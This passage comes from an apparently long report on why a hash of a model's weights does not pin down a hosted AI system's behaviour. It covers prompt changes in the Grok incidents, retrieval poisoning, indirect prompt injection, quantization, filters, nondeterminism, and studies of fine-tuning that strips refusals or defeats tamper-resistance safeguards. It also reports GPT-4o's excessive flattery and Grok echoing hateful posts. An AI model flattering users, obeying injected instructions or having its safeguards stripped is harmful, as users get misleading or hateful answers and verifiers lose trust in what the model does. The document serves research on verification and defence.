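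Text can also act as a safeguard. In another experiment, the user's message contained the harmful examples and an instruction to follow them, and between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned. When Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence, they found no misaligned answers among the 105 for each of the four combinations they tried. They didn't test determined attackers, who might get around such a message. Still, an operator who deleted it would remove a protection that worked in this test, and the weight hash would still match.

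A weight hash would have helped the researchers themselves. They note that the names of closed models don't refer to fixed versions, and they could only record the date of each run. If a provider had replaced a model during the study, the researchers might not have known.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Two incidents at xAI, the company that develops Grok, show how much a change to a system prompt can affect the behavior of a public service. On X, Grok publicly answers users who address it in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects.

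According to xAI's statement, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that whoever made it had bypassed its prompt review process. It promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

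Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the software that prepares the bot's input. The company said the update had restored old instructions and was active for 16 hours. It tested the instructions one by one to find the ones responsible. They included lines telling Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said these lines led the bot to prioritize an engaging reply over its other values and to echo hateful posts earlier in the thread.

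xAI's statement in May mentioned only the prompt. In July the company said explicitly that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If these accounts are right, a hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after each incident, and a verifier who checked only the hash would have reported no change. Outsiders had to take the company's word for this because the model was closed. An attested weight hash would have let them confirm that part of the account and concentrate on the prompt and the software around the model.

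The July incident also shows a weakness in publishing prompts as a remedy. The serving program assembles the final prompt from several pieces, and in this case old code added instructions that the company had meant to retire. Someone who read a published prompt file could not be sure that it contained everything the model received. The harmful replies also depended on other users' posts, so even the full instructions would not have been enough to reproduce them.

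### Retrieved documents and stored memory

Many services add text to the prompt that no person chose for that conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation, the operator splits a collection of documents into passages and uses a separate network, the embedding model, to turn each into a vector. An index stores the vectors with their passages. When a question arrives, the server turns it into a vector in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and pastes their text into the prompt. The model then processes the passages like any other text in its context.

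Suppose the benefits office's index contains a circular saying that disputed claims go to a caseworker, and the circular's vector is (1, 1). A claimant's question has the vector (2, 1). If the server measures similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, the circular scores 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. If nothing else scores higher, the model receives the circular and refers the claim to a caseworker.

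Now a clerk adds a memo about clearing the backlog. It tells staff to reject claims that lack evidence. Its vector is (2, 0), so it scores 2·2 + 1·0 = 4. If the server retrieves only the best match, it now returns the memo instead of the circular, and the model may start to reject disputed claims. Nobody has edited the circular, the system prompt or the weights. The clerk may not have known that the memo would affect disputed claims, because that depends on the vectors the embedding model assigns to the two texts.

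The retrieved text can change even without a new document. A different embedding model changes all the vectors, splitting the documents differently changes the passages, and retrieving five passages instead of one would bring the circular back alongside the memo. A regulator could not work out what text the model was given from a copy of the documents alone. Retrieval can also supply knowledge that the developer removed from the training data.

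Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval. They built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and had the server retrieve eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers to relevant finance questions and 2.6% of answers to relevant sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt instructed the model to continue in the style of the same documents, the figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect barely spread to other subjects. With the finance documents in the prompt, 4.5% of answers to the general questions were misaligned under the instruction to continue and none were when the documents served as evidence, but this difference was not statistically significant.

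These results are mildly reassuring about retrieval, at least for Gemini, because bad documents did little harm as long as the prompt presented them as evidence. But an outsider can write a document that contains instructions for the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Liu and colleagues cite work on it from 2023 onward, along with attacks that manipulate which passages the server retrieves. The benefits office would be exposed if it indexed letters from claimants. Any service that searches the web is also exposed, because it reads pages that strangers can edit at any time.

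With stored memory, the model also writes some of the text in its own prompts. In a typical design, the model writes short notes during a conversation, and the server saves them and adds some to the prompt at the start of a later conversation. If the model wrongly notes that a claimant has withdrawn a dispute, it may rely on that note months later. If a note came from a hostile instruction in a letter, the instruction can affect later conversations too. Two claimants who ask the same question may get different answers from the same weights and system prompt, because the server has stored different notes about them.

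How the server presents these notes may matter too. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to continue the bad examples, Grok did so mostly when the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, while Gemini also followed examples in a tool's output or in documents. The researchers warn that replaying a model's past answers can set a policy for new ones.

An operator can freeze a system prompt for months, but freezing an index or a memory would defeat its purpose. The benefits office needs the latest circulars, and a claimant expects the service to remember what they said last week. A regulator who approved a hash of the whole index would have to approve a new one each time a circular was added, and a hash that covered the memory would change with nearly every conversation.

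## The inference configuration and how it changes

The benefits office's document index changes whenever a clerk adds a circular, and other parts of the system change on their own schedules. These parts and the weights make up the inference configuration. The table lists the components of a typical hosted model, who usually controls them and how often they tend to change. The last column shows whether a weight hash or a measurement of the serving program taken at launch would reveal a change.

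| Component | Who sets it | How often it changes | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | With each release | Weight hash |
| Adapters | Operator or customer | Anywhere from never to every request | Neither |
| Injected vectors, including learned prefixes | Operator | At any time | Neither |
| Chat template and system prompt | Developer supplies the template, operator writes the prompt | Template rarely, prompt every few days or weeks | Neither |
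| Retrieval index | Operator, and whoever writes the documents | Daily or continuously | Neither |
| Tools | Operator and outside companies | Whenever one of them updates a tool | Neither |
| Input and output filters | Operator | Often, as new kinds of misuse appear | Measurement if built into the serving program, otherwise neither |
| Decoding settings | Operator or user | Possibly with every request | Neither |
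| Numerical format | Operator | When hardware or budgets change | Measurement if the program fixes the format, otherwise neither |
| Serving code | Operator and the software's authors | Every few days or weeks | Measurement |
| Hardware | Operator or cloud company | Possibly with every request | Neither, though an attestation usually identifies the chip |

Tools are functions, such as a web search or a database query, that the model can call while answering. The server adds the results to the context, so a company that changes its search engine also changes the model's input.

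An operator can bring more of these components under the measurement by deliberately building them into the serving program. A thorough inspection of the model's files is not enough. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, describe a scanner that checks the SHA-256 hash of each weight file and separately checks adapters, quantization and the tokenizer. In a trial, it blocked a file in which they had altered a single byte. The scanner does not cover retrieval, tools or the details of deployment.

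Even a careful developer can change several components within weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains why users of its programming assistant had complained of worse answers that spring. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that line, but it lowered the score by 3% on one test in a broader set run later. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), none of these changes affected the model weights, so a weight hash would have matched throughout.

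### Temperature and sampling

The decoding settings determine how the program picks a token from the network's scores. The most important setting is the temperature, T. If token i has the score sᵢ, the program picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(sᵢ / T)

At temperature 0, the system always picks the token with the highest score. In the two-by-two example, a disputed claim scores 1 for "refer" and 0 for "reject", so the system never rejects it at temperature 0, but rejects it 12% of the time at 0.5 and 27% of the time at 1. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a threshold. At temperature 1, "refer" has a probability of 73%, so with a threshold of 0.7 it is the only token kept and the system never rejects the claim.

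*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how sampling temperature and random seed affect refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. Another model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the classification varied between the five runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it varied for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the classifier, which sometimes labeled similar answers differently.

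Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but not more compliant on average. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the answers became less coherent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A regulator who asks each test question once should therefore expect some wrong verdicts. One who tests at a different temperature from the live service may underestimate how often the service makes unusual decisions.

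### Rounding the weights at load time

Quantization at load time saves memory by rounding weights, often stored in 16 bits, to values that take fewer bits. It leaves the weight files and their hash unchanged. A common 4-bit method splits the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of sixteen evenly spaced levels. It also stores two 16-bit numbers per group to record where the levels lie, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

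Suppose a layer has the matrix [1.4 0.4; 0.6 1.6] and receives the input (2, 1). Its scores are 3.2 for "refer" and 2.8 for "reject", so the output is "refer". If the grid allows only whole numbers, the matrix rounds to [1 0; 1 2]. The scores are then 2 and 4, and the output changes to "reject".

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a refusal. Its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%, but also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations 18.0% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so 24.2% of the time. The third model showed no significant change in either test,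 and neither did 8-bit copies of any of the three.

These copies were converted files with their own hashes, so a hash check would have detected them. But a server that applied the same rounding while loading the original files would compute with the same rounded weights as the copies and pass the check.

The number of bits does not predict the effect. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same size, the changes averaged out to almost zero. A popular alternative format that uses 5 bits per weight affected neither Llama nor Qwen, but another format of the same size did affect Qwen. A verifier therefore needs to know the exact rounding method, because knowing that the model runs "in 4 bits" is not enough to predict the effect.

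Averages over several models can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused, on average, 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

A server can also round the key-value cache and leave the weights alone, so even a hash of the weights in GPU memory would match. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them with a 16-bit cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% with a 4-bit cache, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, so it must also have started to refuse others.

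### Templates and filters

The chat template, which arranges and labels the pieces of the prompt, usually comes with the model as a small text file that the operator can replace. Some templates also insert text. Llama's template adds the date, and Kaya had to keep that date constant so that runs on different days would be comparable.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on the same 200 mathematics questions with and without their templates. All six were less accurate with the template, most of them substantially. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that switching the template on or off also changes how a model talks about itself, and that a steering vector can reproduce this effect. So the same behavior can come from two different rows of the table, neither of which the weight hash covers.

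An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model and can block it. An output filter checks each answer before it is sent and can block it too. A filter may be a list of forbidden words or a separate neural network with its own weights. Suppose the benefits office has an output filter that stops any rejection of a disputed claim and sends the case to a caseworker. The regulator would see no such rejections in its test, even if the model often produced them. If the operator later switched the filter off, those rejections would reach claimants, and the weight hash would still match.

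How much a filter lets through depends on its accuracy. In the test with supplied opening words, Kaya had a 14-billion-parameter model classify the answers, then labeled a sample by hand. The classifier flagged 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, while the estimate from the hand labels was 38.3%. Used as an output filter, the classifier would have let through harmful answers making up at least 17% of all answers. Much of the gap arose because the test cut answers off after 128 tokens, often just as the model began to comply, so a filter that read whole answers would probably do better. But an operator could easily change what users see by a similar amount by replacing one filter model with another.

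### Different answers at temperature zero

The same model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, when the answer should always be the same. This happens because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "refer" is the sum of 100 and four terms of 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the score stays at 100. If it adds the small terms first, they come to 1.6, and the total of 101.6 rounds to 102. If the score for "reject" is 101, the model rejects the claim in the first case and refers it in the second.

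The order of addition usually varies because a server handles requests together in batches, and the batch size changes. When a batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole row by itself, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a row between several cores and combine their partial sums. A claimant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people attribute the varying order to the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that this is usually not the cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time.

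The company sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in another serving program.

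Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls the random choice between tokens but not the arithmetic that produces their scores (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Processing requests one at a time doesn't always help either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) still found differences with this setup, because reusing cached keys and values changes how many tokens the GPU processes at once.

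The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, but small deviations can grow when a model reasons at length before it answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. In a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve setups. The competition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model's AIME accuracy was the same in all twelve setups.

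This variation makes it harder to check an operator's logs. A regulator who repeats a logged request may get a different answer even if nothing has changed. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a changed configuration. A shift in the overall rate of some decision, like the shifts Kaya measured, is much stronger evidence.

Serving code and hardware can also cause plain errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. The company runs the models on three kinds of chip, and on one of them a compiler bug sometimes made the program drop the most probable token. In the two-by-two example, this would leave only "reject" for a disputed claim. Another bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At its peak, this bug affected 16% of requests to one model, and follow-up messages were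 likely to go to the same wrong server. A verifier could have attested one of the correct servers without knowing which server would answer the next request.

### What a model's name refers to

With so many components changing, it may be unclear which system a test result is about. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give precise definitions for this problem. An identifier i is whatever people use to refer to a system, such as a model name. S is the set of configurations relevant to some class of claims. A resolution r maps an identifier to a configuration in S, or to ⊥ if it leads to none. The result can depend on the circumstances c of an observation, such as the time, the user and the region. The resolution is stable for i over a context C if there is a single configuration s such that

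r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

This property is called referential stability. A claim about an identifier i is bound if i resolves to the same configuration s throughout the context in which people want to use the claim, and s is not ⊥. Otherwise the claim is unbound. It may still be true of the configuration somebody tested, but later users can't identify that configuration from i.

At the benefits office, the regulator found that "the benefits assistant" referred every disputed claim. Six months later, the same name pointed to a configuration with a different standing instruction. The finding was still true of the original system, but as a claim about "the benefits assistant" over those six months it was unbound, because the name did not identify a single configuration. A researcher who repeated the test and got a different result could not tell from the name whether the regulator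 had made a mistake, the methods differed or the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable only if the configurations differ "materially", which leaves a difficult judgment about which differences count. They include hardware and serving code among the components that may matter. But batch sizes change from moment to moment and can change an answer, so if every such difference counted, almost no hosted service would be stable. What counts as material has to depend on the claim. Batch size matters for a claim that a service always gives the same answer, but hardly for a claim that it refers about 99% of disputed claims.

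A commit in Git, a version control system, passes the test. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its content, so the identifier leads everyone to the same source files as long as somebody keeps a copy. A claim that a particular commit contains a certain function is therefore bound. Git also has branches, which move to newer commits by design, and tags, which people can move but aren't supposed to. A commit identifies only source code, and different compilers can turn the same code into different programs, so a claim about the running program needs more than the commit.

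A dated API snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is more like a tag. The newsletter *Version Drift* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic distinguish between fixed versions and names that move to newer releases. A dated name protects a customer from an announced upgrade, but the customer has to trust the provider to keep the model the same. The filters, serving code and hardware behind the name can also change. A claim about how the service behaves is therefore unbound unless the customer has other evidence about those components.

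Whether a weight hash binds a claim depends on the choice of S. If S contains only sets of weights, the hash is as stable as a Git commit, and a claim such as "these weights contain 8 billion parameters" is bound. If S contains whole configurations, many of them share one hash, including both versions of the benefits assistant. The claim that the assistant refers disputed benefits claims is then unbound, even though the hash matches for both versions.

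A published weight hash can still distinguish a change to the weights from a change to the configuration when the two look the same from outside. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same. OpenAI attributed the problem to a training update, so a weight hash would have changed. It would not have changed in the Claude Code case or, according to xAI's account, in the Grok prompt incidents.

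### A survey of OpenAI's system fingerprints

With each answer, OpenAI's older programming interface returns a field called system_fingerprint, which is closer to an identifier for the whole configuration. The documentation describes the field as identifying the backend configuration that served the request, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

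Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 values, or 11,600 for each of six model names. Every request used the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, and came from one account in the United States.

| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
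| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two randomly chosen answers for one model name have the same fingerprint can't be higher than the share of that name's most common fingerprint, so it is below 19% even for the most stable name in the survey. The dated names had fewer distinct fingerprints than the undated name in the same family, but each still had dozens or more.

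The field seems to carry some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference for test results, and the numbers support this. They also conclude that dated names don't lead to a consistent serving configuration, which is harder to establish because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field's value depends on. The value may change with the group of servers that handles a request or with a minor software update, and neither necessarily affects the answers. The survey counted fingerprints but did not measure whether behavior changed along with them, so a new value doesn't prove that the model behaved differently.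 A repeated value doesn't prove that the model behaved the same way either, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which changes the field doesn't reflect.

The company now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't return it. A regulator who treated each new value as a changed system would have had to retest the service constantly, usually without knowing what had changed.

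## Safety claims that hold for the weights alone

A regulator has to retest a service after a change only if the change could affect the earlier result. Some safety claims cover a range of changes, and for these a matching weight hash can establish more than it did at the benefits office.

Let W be the approved weights. A configuration-specific claim is that one configuration built on W has a certain property. An example is the claim that the benefits assistant refers disputed benefit claims when it runs with its current standing instruction and no attachments. A worst-case claim is that every configuration in a stated set S has the property. S might contain every system that combines W with a standing instruction of up to 2,000 tokens and otherwise matches the tested system.

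Suppose this worst-case claim is true and the operator rewrites the instruction. If the new text has at most 2,000 tokens, the system is still in S, so it still refers disputed claims. The regulator doesn't need to read the text but does need to confirm whatever S restricts, which here means the length of the instruction and all the other components.

A hash of the weights can't support the configuration-specific claim on its own. The verifier also needs evidence about every other component that could affect the property.

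### Why the set needs limits

Without limits on S, almost any claim that a model lacks an ability would be false, whatever its weights. Zeng and Lee proved that large enough adapters can turn a transformer into another transformer of the same dimensions. A long enough learned prompt can make even a model with random weights approximate a wide range of functions. An operator could also give the model a tool that forwards each question to a more capable model. In each case the attachment supplies the ability, so no test of W could rule it out.

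The limits have to suit the property. In the two-by-two example, the disputed claim (1, 0) scores 1 for "refer" and 0 for "reject". A limit on rank doesn't protect this decision, because a rank-1 adapter was enough to reverse it. A limit on strength does. Let m be the greatest length that BAx can have when x has length 1. The adapter can then move the output for (1, 0) by a distance of at most m, which changes the gap between the two scores by at most √2 · m. The gap starts at 1, so the layer refers the claim whenever

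m < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

This claim is proven for the worst case across infinitely many adapters. A verifier who had matched the weight hash would only have to check m, not the adapter's purpose.

Nobody has a comparable result for a large model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes research on mathematically verifiable safety limits as promising but not yet demonstrated at frontier scale. Researchers instead set a budget and look for the worst outcome they can get within it.

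### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Most of these searches use fine-tuning, which normally produces a new weight file with a new hash. They still matter for a verifier who relies on the old hash, because an operator could store the difference between the two files separately and add it at run time, like an unmerged adapter.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and, for example, several million dollars' worth of GPU time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This limit makes sense because an attacker who could build one would not need OpenAI's weights.

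Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

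The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The cybersecurity version scored below o3, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

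So the claim that the model refuses unsafe requests failed almost completely within this budget, while the claim that it stays below High held. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the maximum, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Few developers publish similar tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model that was reported to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before its release.

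### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI had also roughly halved the data from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. This had little visible effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. The filtered models scored near chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. Their general abilities did not noticeably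 suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the others.

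However, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented the models from using the supplied abstracts. But no model, with or without circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

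The claim that these models lack the knowledge is therefore fairly well supported if S contains only adapters within the tested budget, but it is false if S also includes documents that contain the knowledge. For example, a benefits model that never saw form 12 in training can still answer questions about it when the circular is in its prompt.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can pick up a tendency to comply with harmful requests without any precise knowledge. If so, a developer can't make a model refuse reliably just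 by filtering its training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They measured how much less computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens made training about 7,000 times less efficient for medicine, while filtering documents made it about 30 times less efficient.

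Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to get worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that increased the model's prediction error on medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model's error on such text down to that of an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

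| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

Filtering documents failed after 100,000 tokens here, but lasted for 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' models. The models, filters and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how failure was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, without learning many of the facts needed to answer questions. A claim that a safeguard survives a given amount of fine-tuning means little unless it specifies the test.

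### Safeguards added after training

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to protect finished models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to block the recovery of weapons-related knowledge while still letting users fine-tune the model on harmless subjects such as economics. The paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks.

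Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise. For RepNoise, they used the published model and the original code and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, running the test with five random orders. They found that trying different random seeds could be enough to defeat both safeguards. The original RepNoise test had always used the same order, so it had covered only one of a very large number of possible orders.

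In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically, testing 21 open-weight models, five of them with special safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. A score between 0 and 1 measured how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmful answers under its most effective attack. TAR lowered one Llama model's highest score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test had already fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

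Adapters, which an operator can keep unmerged, did almost as much damage as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much depends on the limits of S. They tuned a safeguard called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. This lowered one Qwen model's score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of the safeguard kept any of the models they tried below 0.82. A developer could honestly claim that the Qwen model withstands the weak attack, but a regulator would be wrong to rely on that claim if the operator could run a stronger one.

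An operator may be able to change a model's behavior without training it, which would keep the hash valid. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper, argues that testing only fine-tuning is incomplete because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, an attack on the internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this route isn't always the most damaging. But a worst-case claim based only on fine-tuning doesn't cover such attacks.

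### Four claims

The claim that a model **"refuses request type R"** is false for gpt-oss and for every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, if it must hold under every adapter that takes little compute to train. It can still be true of one configuration, but the verifier then needs attestation of nearly everything else used in inference, including adapters, prompts, filters and serving code. If a separate filter does the refusing, its weights matter more than the model's.

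If **"lacks knowledge K"** means that the base model can't answer questions about K unaided, the verifier needs only the hash and a trustworthy test result for the same weights, because a new system prompt doesn't change what the base model can do alone. If it means that the service won't provide K, the verifier also needs attestation of any adapters, prompts, documents, stored notes and tools that could supply it. Users can also paste K into their messages, but then they already have it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people could use without the model. The model might still help them understand or apply what they found.

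**"Cannot complete task T with any adapter trained under budget B"** is a worst-case claim, so the adapter can contain anything, but the verifier has to check that its training stayed within B. The adapter file doesn't show this, since a 26-byte adapter may have taken an hour or a month to train. The operator would need attested training records, such as those Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor could sign, or B would have to be larger than any training budget the operator could have.

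B should also cover data. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, but they relied on a dataset and tests that others had spent over $200,000 making. The claim also needs limits on context, tools and the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues, for example, estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges given 367 attempts at each. The verifier needs evidence that the live system stays within these limits.

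The claim that a model **"was not trained after date D"** is about the history of the weights, so the live configuration doesn't affect it. The verifier needs a reliable record that somebody published the hash on or before D, such as an entry in a transparency log. If the hash is collision-resistant, the file must have existed by then, and any later training would have changed it. If the hash first appears after D, the weights may still predate D, but the verifier needs attested training records to establish that. A claim that no part of the system was trained after D also requires dated hashes for every adapter, learned prefix and filter model.

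### Searches and proofs

Most worst-case claims rest on a finite search, which is their main weakness. In the two-by-two example, suppose a tester tries only adapters that raise the "reject" score and leave the "refer" score alone. These don't change the decision until m reaches 1, so the tester reports that all adapters with m below 1 are safe. But the adapter with B = (−0.57, 0.57) and A = (1, 0) has an m of about 0.81 and gives the disputed claim the scores (0.43, 0.57), so the layer rejects it. The tester overestimated the limit by about 40% because the search missed the worst direction.

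Real searches face the same problem with billions of directions. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that safeguard developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in tests by other people was several hundred. Even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

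A proof would remove this uncertainty, but the first results are discouraging. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study safeguards that slow down further training. They describe a method that provably does this if nobody is trying to get around it. They also prove that, for a broad class of such safeguards, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. This result may not apply to other kinds of safeguard, or to a claim about a set S that excludes the extra parameters.

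Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, and compare them to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. For a model, the equivalent would be a statement that a named team, with a stated budget and methods, failed to get the weights with a given hash to complete task T. The hash lets other teams attack exactly the same weights. If one of them succeeds within the stated limits, the claim fails for every copy, even though each copy still matches its hash. A regulator who accepts such claims therefore needs a way to withdraw them.

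## Whether attestation must cover the whole configuration

A verifier can rely on a safety claim only if the live system is one of the systems the claim covers. This is the starting point of the argument for attesting more than the weights, which has six steps:

1. The verifier wants to know whether the system's outputs have some property P.
2. The outputs depend on the whole configuration as well as on the user's message.
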